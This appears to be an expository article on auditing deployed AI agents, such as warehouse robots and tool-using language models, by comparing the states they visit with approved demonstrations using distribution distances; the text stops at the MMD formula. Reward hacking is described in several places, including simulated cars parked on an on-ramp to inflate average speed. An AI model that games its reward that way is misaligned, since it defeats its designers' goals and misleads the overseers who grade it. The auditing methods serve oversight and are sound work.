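# Auditing deployed agents by comparing the states they visit with approved demonstrations

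## What the audit compares

The audit compares the states a deployed AI agent visits, meaning the situations it gets into, with those in runs somebody has already approved. An agent here is any system that acts repeatedly and whose earlier actions affect what it meets later, such as a warehouse robot, a traffic controller, or a language model that works through a company's files with software tools. The auditor has some reason for confidence if the two collections of states are similar, and looks closer if they differ a lot. Auditors usually measure the difference with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to rearrange one collection into the other, but other distances also work.

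The auditor has two sets of records. The deployment logs hold episodes, which are complete runs of the agent, and nobody has marked which were unsafe. The reference demonstrations are episodes that someone has approved as acceptable, often runs in which a person did the task by remote control.

The auditor has no score worth trusting. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The logs may well contain that reward, but an agent can score well on it while doing badly by the designers' goal, which is called reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a simulated motorway junction where the designers wanted short commutes and rewarded high average speed. The larger networks learned to park the self-driving cars on the on-ramp so that traffic on the main road never had to slow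 down for them. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the parked cars stuck on the ramp, and an auditor who graded the controller by its logged reward would pass it.

Often the auditor can't run the agent either, because the vendor doesn't share it. Such an auditor has less to work with than those in much of the related literature. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) also starts from a fixed set of logs, but its auditor knows the agent's decision rule, has rewards in the logs, and aims to estimate how much reward the agent would collect. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses optimal transport to catch failing robots. Its method is very close to the audit described here, except that it passes the camera images through the robot's own vision network first. An auditor with only the logs would need a substitute for that network.

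### States, actions and policies in a warehouse

One example of a deployed agent is a robot that carries bins from shelves to packing stations. Its state is the recorded description of the robot and its surroundings at one step: position, speed, load, battery charge, and perhaps the distance to the nearest person. Its action is what it does at that step, such as turning left or braking. An episode is one delivery, recorded as a sequence of states and, if the operator logged them, actions. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

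An audit can compare only what was recorded about each state. VDA (2026), the German automotive industry's association, publishes a standard for messages between mobile robots and fleet-control software, which specifies orders, actions and state under separate headings. ROS's *VDA5050State*, a message definition for the Robot Operating System, has fields for the current order, the status of the current action, the last waypoint reached, whether the drives are running, and the battery charge. In TU Dresden's model of the standard's state message, position and velocity are optional. An auditor who received only these fields could not tell whether a robot was passing an empty aisle or a crouching worker.

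### Occupancy

To compare behaviour, the auditor needs to turn a heap of episodes into a distribution. The standard object is the state-action occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each pair of state and action. In its discounted form it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a) + \gamma\,P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\right],$$

where π is the policy, Pₜ(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor in front brings the total to exactly 1. (Some papers leave the factor out, and their occupancies then total 1/(1−γ).) Adding up over actions gives the state occupancy, in which Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, whatever the action:

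$$\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s) + \gamma\,P_1(s) + \gamma^2 P_2(s) + \cdots\right].$$

The discount comes from the theory of training, where it keeps infinite sums finite, and it suits an auditor badly. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 gets less than one per cent of the weight of a collision at step 0. Real logs are finite anyway, so the natural thing is to count every step equally and use the plain histogram of visited states:

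$$\hat p(s) = \frac{\text{number of logged steps spent in } s}{\text{number of logged steps}}.$$

If a robot's states during a delivery are shelf, aisle, aisle, crossing and packing station, the histogram assigns 2/5 to the aisle and 1/5 to each other place. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) call this a "bag-of-states" view because it records how often each state occurred but not the order. A robot that drove the same route backwards would produce the same histogram.

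Unless the audit adjusts for episode length, long episodes contribute more steps and so dominate the pooled histogram. Li and colleagues treat an episode that ends early as if it stayed in a special terminal state until the time limit. With a limit of 200 steps, a run that stops after 40 has 80 per cent of its mass in the terminal state. This is useful when runs end early because of a crash, but unhelpful when they end early because the agent made a delivery quickly.

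### Three things to compare

An auditor could compare how the two policies act in a given state, where they end up, or both together.

The action distribution is the set of probabilities a policy gives to its possible actions in a given state. Comparing action distributions can be badly misleading, because small differences in action can accumulate into large differences in the states visited. Suppose that in a clear aisle the approved policy turns into a narrow side passage with probability 0.01 per step and the deployed policy with probability 0.03, and that either robot, once inside, gets out with probability 0.05 per step. In the clear aisle, the action distributions differ by only 0.02 in total variation (half the sum of absolute differences, where 1 means no overlap). But in the long run the approved robot spends 0.01/0.06, about 17 per cent, of its time in the passage, and the deployed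 one spends 0.03/0.08, or 37.5 per cent, so the state occupancies differ by 0.21, about ten times as much.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the approved one had a similar action distribution but drove the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They then trained new agents on flawed rewards, with a penalty for departing from an approved base policy, and varied what the penalty measured. Scores in the diabetes simulator are in thousands, and closer to zero is better. The base policy scored −72.6. Agents trained with a penalty on action distributions scored −74.8, compared with −54.7 for a penalty on state occupancies and −47.6 for a penalty on state-action occupancies.

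Comparing states alone did not always give the best results. In the traffic simulator, under the same chi-squared version of the penalty, the state-only variant scored −2.18 thousand, worse than −1.29 thousand for action distributions and −1.15 thousand for state-action occupancies. These results are about training rather than detection, but they are a decent reason to log actions whenever possible.

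*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) writes the state-action occupancy as the probability of the action in the state times the occupancy of the state. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) cites a proof that, among fixed policies that look only at the current state, each state-action occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. Two policies with the same state occupancy, however, can still act differently. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their guarantee carries over to states alone if the true reward does not depend on the action. An auditor who compares only states cannot detect a wrong action that leaves no trace in the recorded state.

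The three comparisons make different demands on the logs:

- Action distributions need both states and actions, and either many visits to the same state or permission to query the policy there. With continuous positions and speeds, a robot hardly ever revisits exactly the same state, so an auditor with logs alone has to group similar states first.
- State occupancies need only states. This is why they suit demonstrations that came without actions, such as video.
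- State-action occupancies need states and actions recorded on the same clock, in both the logs and the demonstrations.

If actions are missing, pairs of consecutive states can partly replace them. These pairs contain some information about what the agent did and a little about the order in which it visited states. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) trains agents to match the distribution of these pairs.

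The record can be much more detailed for software agents. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) logs every tool call, resource access, message between components and state transition, along with snapshots of the environment before and after the run. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) sorted the risks in existing safety benchmarks by where the evidence appears. Of 3,057 entries for ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web-browsing agents, 2,235 had evidence in the proposed action or its arguments, and another 577 had evidence in a pattern across steps. A histogram of states without actions or order would probably miss many of the risks in both groups.

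### Has the agent changed, or which runs look wrong?

An auditor may want to know whether the deployment as a whole has moved away from the reference, or which episodes a person should read. People tend to treat these questions as one, but they need different calculations.

To audit the deployment as a whole, the auditor pools all the logged episodes and compares them with the demonstrations. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) makes a similar comparison between language-model agents' runs with and without a package of added instructions. It turns each run into a vector and tests whether the average has shifted. The average shifted in six of seven configurations, in at least one of two descriptions of the runs. The test detects a change in behaviour but does not show whether the change was for the better.

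Pooling states across episodes hides rare events almost completely. Among 10,000 episodes of equal length, one disastrous episode can shift the pooled histogram by at most 0.0001 in total variation. The auditor has to measure each episode separately to find it.

But comparing single episodes with the pooled demonstrations can make normal behavior look abnormal. Suppose half the demonstrations use the east aisle and half the west, with no states in common. An ordinary delivery by the east aisle is then 0.5 away from the pool, because no single run can use both aisles. Yu and colleagues instead compare each run with every demonstration separately and keep the smallest distance. Their method would not detect that a fleet had stopped using the west aisle, since each run would still match some demonstration well. An auditor who wants to detect both unusual runs and changes across the fleet should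 therefore do both calculations.

### From imitation to measurement

The comparison comes from imitation learning, which trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. An older approach first infers a cost function under which the expert's behaviour looks best, then trains an agent to minimise that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that this procedure amounts to looking for a policy whose state-action occupancy is close to the expert's. With no restriction on the cost function, the two occupancies match exactly.

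Exact matching is useless in practice because a finite set of demonstrations omits most state-action pairs. A learner that matched it exactly would have to avoid every omitted pair, even those the expert left out only by chance. An auditor has the same problem, since a state missing from fifty demonstrations may be forbidden or just uncommon. For the learner, the alternative is a smoother penalty on the difference between its occupancy and the expert's, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates as the Jensen-Shannon divergence together with a term that favours varied actions.

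A distance used to train an agent can also be used to evaluate it. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, trained simulated walking robots to reduce a transport distance between their state-action pairs and an expert's. They also reported that distance to measure how well the imitation had worked, because the true reward of a task is generally unknown. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, measured distances between successive policies during training, using state-action pairs from each policy's runs. Yu and colleagues measured distance during deployment, with real robots pouring marbles and folding towels. A detector doesn't need to learn from examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports detecting kinds of robot failure that were absent from the detector's training data.

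An imitation learner is supposed to end up close to the expert, but a deployed agent being audited may not have been trained on the reference demonstrations, and it may have found a better way to do the job.

### The assumption underneath

The method relies on the assumption that unsafe behaviour shows up as unusual states. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that a robot run that stays far from every demonstration has probably left the task and will fail. Laidlaw and colleagues found that reward-hacking policies usually reached combinations of state and action that were very unlikely under the base policy, such as stopping for good on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

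If an agent's harm is the sum of harms at single steps, each depending only on the state and action at that step, then its expected discounted total is the average harm under the state-action occupancy, divided by 1−γ. Two policies with identical occupancies therefore do the same expected harm, and the auditor can conclude this without knowing what the harms are. This reasoning fails when harm depends on a stretch of time. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, which a safe-or-unsafe label on single states cannot capture.

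A large distance does not imply harm. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds with three agents: a safe one, a reward hacker, and an "oracle" trained on the true reward. Each agent's score was its observed reward minus a weight times its occupancy distance from the safe agent. In many cases, no weight ranked the oracle above both other agents. For example, if the hacker earns more observed reward than the oracle and is no farther from the safe agent, it scores higher than the oracle at every weight. An auditor who saw only the distances in such a case would be at least as likely to flag the oracle as the hacker.

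So a flag is a reason to go and read an episode, and the audit has to keep the number of pointless flags low enough for people to read them all. In order, the work goes like this:

1. Choose the demonstrations and match them to the logged episodes by task and conditions, so that a change in workload does not look like a change in behaviour.
2. Choose a distance between distributions, which settles whether a small departure from the reference counts for less than a large one.
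3. Decide what goes into a state and how far apart any two states are.
4. Compute the distance from the logged samples, for the whole deployment, for single episodes, or for both.
5. Measure how far acceptable episodes lie from one another, and set the threshold for a flag from that.
6. Read the flagged episodes and decide whether they were unsafe, or merely new.

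## Choosing demonstrations and matching them to the logs

The audit treats its reference demonstrations as normal behaviour, so any fault in them affects every distance measured from them. "Approved" may mean that a safety engineer watched each run from start to finish, or that a manager signed off a month of deliveries because every bin arrived. The auditor needs to know who approved the episodes, how much of each episode they looked at, and which tasks and conditions they had in mind, because approval for night work in an empty hall doesn't cover day work among people.

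Checking only the outcome takes little work, but it can miss the differences an audit is meant to find. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained two policies for each of several simulated robots, one with a penalty for breaking a safety limit and one without. For a walking robot with a joint-speed limit, the safe and unsafe policies earned average rewards of 939.74 and 940.06 per episode, but their average safety costs were 56.14 and 377.58, respectively. A reviewer who saw only the task score would have approved both. *SafeDICE* chose policies that were equally good at the task, so the numbers don't show how often this happens in practice, but they are a good reason to require that someone watched whole episodes, or at least a random sample of them.

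### Where a reference can come from

Human demonstrations are useful because a person chose every action and can explain it. They are also expensive, so there are usually few of them. People steer robots differently from how robots steer themselves, so some distance between the demonstrated and logged states is normal even when both are safe.

Episodes from a trusted older policy are plentiful and were recorded with the same sensors on the same tasks. With these as demonstrations, the auditor measures how behavior has changed since the older version. If that version took corners too fast and nobody noticed, a new version that does the same will match it well.

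Designers can also write down the reference distribution without demonstrations. In *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2024) trained an agent to cross a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. They gave the goal a safety value of 1 and every other cell a value of 1 minus 0.3 for each border or obstacle next to it. During training, they added a term based on the optimal transport plan between the agent's state occupancy and these values. The agent hit obstacles about 30 per cent less often than one trained with standard Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

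These values would make a poor reference for an audit because they rate how safe each cell is, whereas an audit needs the share of time an acceptable agent spends there. On an empty grid of that size, the values add up to about 207, so scaling them to total 1 assigns about half a per cent of the time to every open cell and to the goal. An agent that went straight to the goal would be far from this reference, while one that wandered around the middle of the grid would be close. Shahrooei and Baheri concede that an accurate risk distribution is hard to define in complex environments.

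Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in *f-IRL* that writing a distribution can still be easier than demonstrating one. A designer can state that an expert never enters certain unsafe states, or describe reaching a target as a bell curve centred on it. Ni and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm, whose fingertip positions had to match a bell curve around one goal or two curves around two goals. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) likewise taught simulated arms a range of pushing behaviours from hand-written state distributions. These settings are fairly simple, and it's hard to see how anyone would write a believable distribution over speed, load, battery charge and the positions of nearby people at once.

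A hand-written distribution may also be impossible for any policy to produce. Zhu and colleagues explain that occupancy follows a conservation rule, under which an agent's time in a state has to come from episodes that start there or from moves into it from other states. Suppose a robot must use a crossing to get from the shelves to the packing stations, but the designer gives the crossing zero probability because it is dangerous. A five-step delivery with one step on the crossing is then at least 0.2 away from the reference in total variation, however carefully the robot drives. An auditor with a list of forbidden states should search the logs for them directly instead of computing a distance.

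### Unsafe episodes among the approved ones

A few bad episodes in the reference set usually make a detector miss more bad episodes without making it raise more false alarms. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies detectors that score each item for strangeness and flag a new item if it ranks high enough among the reference scores. Outliers hidden in the reference set tend to take up the top ranks. With 1,000 reference episodes and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector flags a new episode only if at most nine reference episodes score at least as high. If the 30 highest reference scores belong to bad episodes that slipped through, the new episode has to score higher than at least 21 of them to be flagged.

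Bashari and colleagues mixed 5 per cent of outliers into the reference for six sets of images, again with a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The actual rate fell to 0.4 per cent, and a clean reference would have caught almost twice as many outliers. Deleting the most suspicious 5 per cent without checking them also removed odd but legitimate items, and false alarms rose to 3.6 per cent. It worked better to have someone label the 50 most suspicious items and remove only the true outliers. Detection then rose to 1.79 times that of the uncleaned reference, with false alarms at 0.8 per cent. An auditor can do much the same by ranking the demonstrations by their distance from one another and reading the 50 most distant.

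The audit only works if bad episodes differ from the demonstrations. If every demonstrator drives too close to people, runs that do the same will look typical, and no ranking will bring them to the top. When the auditor uses each logged run's smallest distance to any demonstration, as Yu and colleagues did, a single bad demonstration is enough to let every run that copies it pass.

### Demonstrations that never come near a hazard

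The opposite fault is a reference so clean that it contains no information about danger. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes an agent that crosses an 8-by-8 grid and has a 20 per cent chance of moving at random at each step. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6 per cent. Yet all 10,000 demonstrations avoid the unsafe cells, so somebody almost certainly discarded the failures. An agent that learned from these demonstrations entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6 per cent. It had learned where the goal was, but it gave the unsafe cells much the same value as their neighbours.

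Zhou and Li then added counterexamples, which are unsafe runs found by a program that checks the learned policy against a stated limit on the probability of entering an unsafe cell. The new policy's probability was 19.0 per cent with the limit at 20 per cent, and 4.2 per cent with the limit at 5 per cent.

An auditor is slightly better off than the learner, because a logged run moves away from the reference when it enters an undemonstrated state. But the distance can't separate good behaviour from bad within that state. Suppose the demonstrations took place in an empty warehouse, and in deployment two robots each meet a worker during a 40-step delivery. One stops and waits for ten steps, so 10 of its 50 steps, or 20 per cent, are in states with a person nearby. The other drives past at full speed and spends 2 of its 40 steps, or 5 per cent, in such states. The robot that waited is further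 from the reference in total variation, so the auditor would read its episode first.

The remedy is to record demonstrations of hazards, such as workers stepping out, blocked aisles and failed sensors. Where that would endanger people, auditors may have to use staged or simulated encounters. Even then, these demonstrations won't help auditors assess situations that never appear in the deployment logs.

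### What a few bad episodes add

Bad episodes often exist already. Jang and colleagues mention black-box data from crashed vehicles and toxic replies reported by chatbot users. Their training method starts from a handful of episodes labelled bad and a large unlabelled pile of good and bad ones. If a fraction α of the pile came from the bad policy, subtracting that part leaves the good one:

$$p_{\text{good}} = \frac{p_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha\,p_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha}.$$

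Because α is unknown, they estimate it as the smallest value of p_mixed/p_bad over all state-action pairs. They reason that the bad policy does some things that the good one almost never does.

The same arithmetic works with states. Suppose the unlabelled robots spend 70 per cent of their time in aisles, 20 per cent crossing slowly and 10 per cent crossing fast, while the labelled bad runs spend half their time in aisles and half crossing fast. The ratio of the unlabelled share to the bad share is 1.4 for aisles and 0.2 for fast crossings, so α is 0.2. Subtracting the bad runs' contribution and rescaling leaves 75 per cent aisles, 25 per cent slow crossings and no fast ones. If good robots also sometimes cross fast, perhaps to clear the way for an ambulance crew, the estimate of α is too high and the subtraction removes those legitimate crossings too.

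A walking robot trained this way, with 10 labelled bad episodes and 2,000 unlabelled ones, broke its safety limit in almost none of its runs, compared with 22 per cent for one that only copied the unlabelled episodes. The method reduced the rate by less in two other tasks, from 38 to 24 per cent for a four-legged robot with 50 labelled episodes, and from 48 to 34 per cent for a cart balancing a pole with 80.

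These results are about training, so using the subtraction to clean a reference would be a new application of it. It seems safer and simpler to use the labelled bad episodes to test the audit before reading any logs. The auditor can measure the distance from the reference to each bad episode and to some good episodes kept out of the reference. If the bad episodes aren't further away, something is wrong with the reference, the distance measure or the description of states. Passing this test shows only that the audit can detect the kinds of failure somebody has already labelled.

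### Harmless changes that look like violations

Even a faultless reference produces false alarms if the agent is now doing different work. Robots that used to fetch small parts may now fetch tyres from another floor, or start their shifts with half-empty batteries. Jang and colleagues found that some starting positions in the cart-and-pole task made a violation unavoidable, so a batch of runs with more of these positions would look worse even if the policy hadn't changed.

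The agent's surroundings or its own body may also have changed. Ni and colleagues disabled two of the four legs of a simulated walking robot and retrained it for the same goal. It learned to crawl with the two working legs while using the others as supports. Its joint movements would be far from those of the healthy robot, even though crawling was a sensible way to pursue the goal.

The agent may also be better than its demonstrator. A shorter route changes the state occupancy, just as a reckless one does. Matching can't remove this difference, so someone has to read the episodes in full and judge whether the new route is acceptable. If it is, those episodes can be added to the reference. If an auditor added unflagged logs automatically, the reference would gradually shift to follow changes in the agent's behavior.

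The other changes are easier to deal with, because the auditor can compare logs with demonstrations from similar conditions. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a wildlife camera. Its night pictures may contain only wolves and owls, and its owner doesn't want an alarm every night because the daytime animals are missing. An owl in a daytime picture, however, would be a real change. They test whether the data have changed within each context, such as day or night, and let the mix of contexts vary. In their simulations, when the range of contexts narrowed even slightly, the false-alarm rate of ordinary tests was far from the intended rate, while their test stayed close to it.

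For an agent's logs, the procedure would be:

1. Note each episode's task and starting state, using the order system or another record that the agent doesn't control.
2. Sort the logs and the demonstrations into the same groups. Set aside any logged group that has no demonstrations and report it as unaudited.
3. Measure the distance within each group.
4. Average these distances, weighting each group by its share of the logs.

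In symbols, the matched distance is

$$D = \sum_g w_g\, d(p_g, q_g),$$

where g is a group, w_g is its share of the logs, and p_g and q_g are the state distributions of its logged and reference episodes. The individual distances are worth keeping, since a serious change in a small group can disappear in the average.

The groups must depend only on things fixed before the agent acted. If the auditor grouped episodes by route, a robot that had started taking a forbidden shortcut would be compared only with other runs through that shortcut, or the auditor would have to drop the group because it had too few demonstrations. Cobb and Van Looveren also suggest matching on a model's own predictions. That may suit an image classifier, but with an agent it could hide the behaviour being audited.

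### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot handles ground-floor and upstairs orders, and the only state of interest is whether it is on the ramp between floors. All episodes have the same length.

| | Ground-floor orders | Upstairs orders | Time on ramp, ground-floor orders | Time on ramp, upstairs orders | Time on ramp, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
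| March logs | 30% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| April logs | 90% | 10% | 15% | 65% | 20% |

In March, the pooled logs differ from the pooled reference by 0.25 in total variation because there were more upstairs orders. The robots behaved exactly as before on each kind of order. Reweighting the reference to March's mix of orders gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45 per cent on the ramp, which matches the logs.

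In April the pooled difference is zero, even though the robots spent more time on the ramp for both kinds of order, because the shift towards ground-floor work cancelled out the increase. The matched distance is 0.05. Besides preventing false alarms, matching can therefore reveal a change that pooling had hidden.

If episodes differ in length, the weights have to use the same unit as the histograms. If a histogram counts every step equally, each group's weight has to be its share of the steps, not its share of the episodes.

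Finer groups make comparisons fairer but contain fewer episodes, so each distance is noisier. This trade-off is awkward for conditions that vary continuously, such as battery charge. The auditor can divide them into bands or, as Cobb and Van Looveren did, give more weight to pairs of items with similar contexts. They compared this weighting with drawing a subsample of the reference that had the same mix of contexts as the new data. Weighting detected more real changes, especially when the contexts fell into two separate clusters, because the subsampling method still compared items across clusters.

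Matching did not reduce sensitivity much. In an experiment with six broad classes of image, the matched method detected changes better than an ordinary test when only one or two classes had changed, and about equally well when three or more had.

### Has the environment changed, or the policy?

Some distance may remain after matching. If the logs include actions, the auditor can often find out where it comes from. The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor:

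$$p_0(s_0)\;\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\;T(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\;\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\;T(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots$$

p₀ gives the probability of each starting state, π is the policy, and T gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. Only π belongs to the agent. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies this idea to distributions in general. It splits a joint distribution into its causal mechanisms and attributes a change to the mechanisms that changed, which are often only some of them.

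An auditor can check the three in this order:

1. Compare starting states. A difference here can spread through the whole episode even if everything else stayed the same.
2. Compare next states after the same state and action. A difference points to the environment, for example a wet floor on which braking takes longer.
3. Compare actions in the same states. A difference here points to the policy.

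Suppose robots that used to spend an average of 2.5 steps at a crossing now spend 5. In the reference, a robot at the crossing chose to go with probability 0.5 at each step, and this got it across with probability 0.8. It therefore left with probability 0.4 per step and stayed 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps on average. In the logs, it leaves with probability 0.2. The policy may have changed so that the robot is more hesitant and chooses to go only a quarter of the time. Or the robot may choose to go as often as before, but get across with probability only 0.4 because traffic blocks it more. The average time at the crossing is the same in both cases, so an auditor who sees only the states couldn't tell them apart.

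If actions are recorded, the auditor can swap one factor at a time. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a method that combines the current version of some mechanisms with the reference version of the rest to calculate how much each contributed to the shift. In the traffic case, the old policy with the new success rate gives 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 steps, so the environment accounts for all of the change.

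I would not call the environment innocent as soon as step 2 finds a difference, and

 the policy may not be innocent either. A robot that keeps its old speed on a newly wet floor has an unchanged policy and is now dangerous.

The three factors can also affect one another. A robot may start a delivery with a low battery because it skipped charging after the last one, so its own behaviour set the starting state. In a fleet, each robot's environment includes the other robots, so a new policy that makes all of them hesitate will show up as heavier traffic. A change in the environment can also look like a change in policy if the logs don't record it. For example, if the lights fail and the logs don't include brightness, robots that sensibly slow down will seem to have changed their policy.

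### Accepting a reference set

Before computing any distances, the auditor should be able to confirm the following:

- A named person approved the episodes for stated tasks and conditions, and watched whole episodes or a random sample of them.
- The operator has disclosed how many runs it discarded and why, and has handed over the failures.
- Someone has read the demonstrations that lie furthest from the rest, and has checked all of them against explicit limits such as top speed.
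- The set includes encounters with the main hazards, handled correctly.
- Every common task and starting condition in the logs has demonstrations, and the auditor has listed those that don't.
- The demonstrations and the logs use the same sensors, units and time step, and both include actions if possible.
- Known bad episodes, if there are any, come out further from the reference than good episodes kept out of it.
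- Enough approved episodes remain to hold some back for setting the threshold.
- Each addition to the set has a date and an approver, so that a later auditor can undo it.

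## Choosing a distance between state distributions

After accepting a reference and matching it to the logs, the auditor needs a measure of how far apart the two state distributions are. Many measures are available, and they can differ on which of two changes is bigger.

Suppose a warehouse has four locations along a straight line, and a robot's recorded state is just its location. One location is a pedestrian walkway, which the approved robots never enter. In deployment A, the robot spends a tenth of its time in the walkway. In deployment B, the robot stays out of the walkway but spends twice as long at the charger as the approved robots do, perhaps because its battery is getting old.

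| | Aisle (0 m) | Walkway (2 m) | Bay (10 m) | Charger (20 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Deployment A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Deployment B | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Anyone who knew the building would want to hear about A first.

### Comparing shares one location at a time

Let p(s) be the share of logged steps in state s, and q(s) the share in the demonstrations. In symbols, total variation is

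$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_s |p(s)-q(s)|.$$

Total variation is the share of the robot's time that has to change location to turn one distribution into the other. In both deployments, the robot spends 0.05 less of its time in the aisle, 0.05 less in the bay, and 0.10 more somewhere else. Total variation is therefore 0.10 for both, whether the other location is a charger or a place full of pedestrians.

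The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages, over all logged steps, the logarithm of the state's share of the logs divided by its share of the demonstrations. For B it is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.60) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10), or about 0.045 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For A it is infinite, because A's logs include the walkway, which never appears in the demonstrations.

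This puts A above B, but the measure is crude because any visit to a state absent from the demonstrations makes the divergence infinite. It would be infinite even if the robot had spent only one step in a million in the walkway, or had visited a shelf that the operator put up last week. Auditors can avoid infinities by pretending that the demonstrations spent a tiny share of their time in every state, but the result then depends on the share they choose. A's divergence is about 0.37 if they give the walkway 0.001, and about 1.06 if they give it 0.000001.

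The direction of the divergence matters too. KL(q‖p), the divergence of the reference from the deployment, is 0.107 for A and 0.038 for B. It is infinite if the robots never visit a state that appears in the demonstrations. For example, if the demonstrations split their time equally between two aisles and the deployed robots use only one of them, KL(p‖q) is ln 2, about 0.69, while KL(q‖p) is infinite.

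The chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides by the reference share:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s \frac{(p(s)-q(s))^2}{q(s)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence is 0.1125 for B, of which the charger contributes 0.10, and infinite for A. States that are rare in the demonstrations count for much more in chi-squared than in KL. If a state is a hundred times as common in the logs as in the demonstrations, it adds 4.6 times its logged share to KL but about 98 times that share to chi-squared. Made-up shares therefore distort chi-squared even more than KL. With the same two values for the walkway, A's chi-squared divergence is about 10 or about 10,000, depending on which is used.

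Two other distances stay finite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m, so it never divides by zero. The Hellinger distance compares square roots of shares:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_s\left(\sqrt{p(s)}-\sqrt{q(s)}\right)^2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.036 for A and 0.010 for B, and the Hellinger distance is 0.227 for A and 0.101 for B. Both rank A higher because they give more weight to an increase from 0 to 10 per cent than to one from 10 to 20. That ranking is right in this example because the dangerous location happens to be the new one. Both measures would give A the same values if the new location were an empty storeroom.

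### Counting how far the time has moved

None of those formulas contains the distance between locations. Optimal transport does. A transport plan Γ lists how much probability mass moves from each logged state x to each reference state y, so its rows add up to p and its columns to q. With a ground cost c(x,y) for moving one unit of mass, the Wasserstein-1 distance is

$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y).$$

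With distance in metres as the ground cost, the optimal plan in A moves half of the walkway's mass 2 m back to the aisle and half 8 m on to the bay, for a total of 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.5 m. In B, the charger's extra 0.10 has to move back along the building, half of it 10 m to the bay and half 20 m to the aisle, for a total of 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 m.

By this measure, the harmless change is three times as large as the dangerous one. Metres are a poor measure of what the auditor cares about, since the walkway is right next to the aisle and the charger is at the far end of the building. Counting a move into the walkway as much more than two metres would reverse the order. In *Align Your Intents*, Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about an earlier imitation method based on optimal transport, whose results could vary drastically with the choice of cost function,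 for example cosine or Euclidean.

Total variation is the special case of this calculation in which any two different states count as 1 apart, whatever their actual distance. The plan with the smallest total then leaves as much mass as possible where it is. The total equals the mass that moves, which is 0.10 for both deployments.

Raising the length of each move to a power above 1 makes long moves count for more. Squaring the lengths and taking a square root at the end gives the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is 1.84 m for A and 3.87 m for B, so their order stays the same.

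Zhu and colleagues also describe partial optimal transport, which moves only a chosen fraction of the mass and ignores the rest. This helps a learner with faulty demonstrations but could be disastrous in an audit. If the auditor moves only 90 per cent of the mass, the optimal plan in A leaves out the walkway, and the distance drops to zero.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also depends on how far apart the states are, but it needs no transport plan. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits it to Gretton and colleagues (2012). The auditor picks a kernel k, a function that gives two states a high score if they are similar, and calculates

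$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

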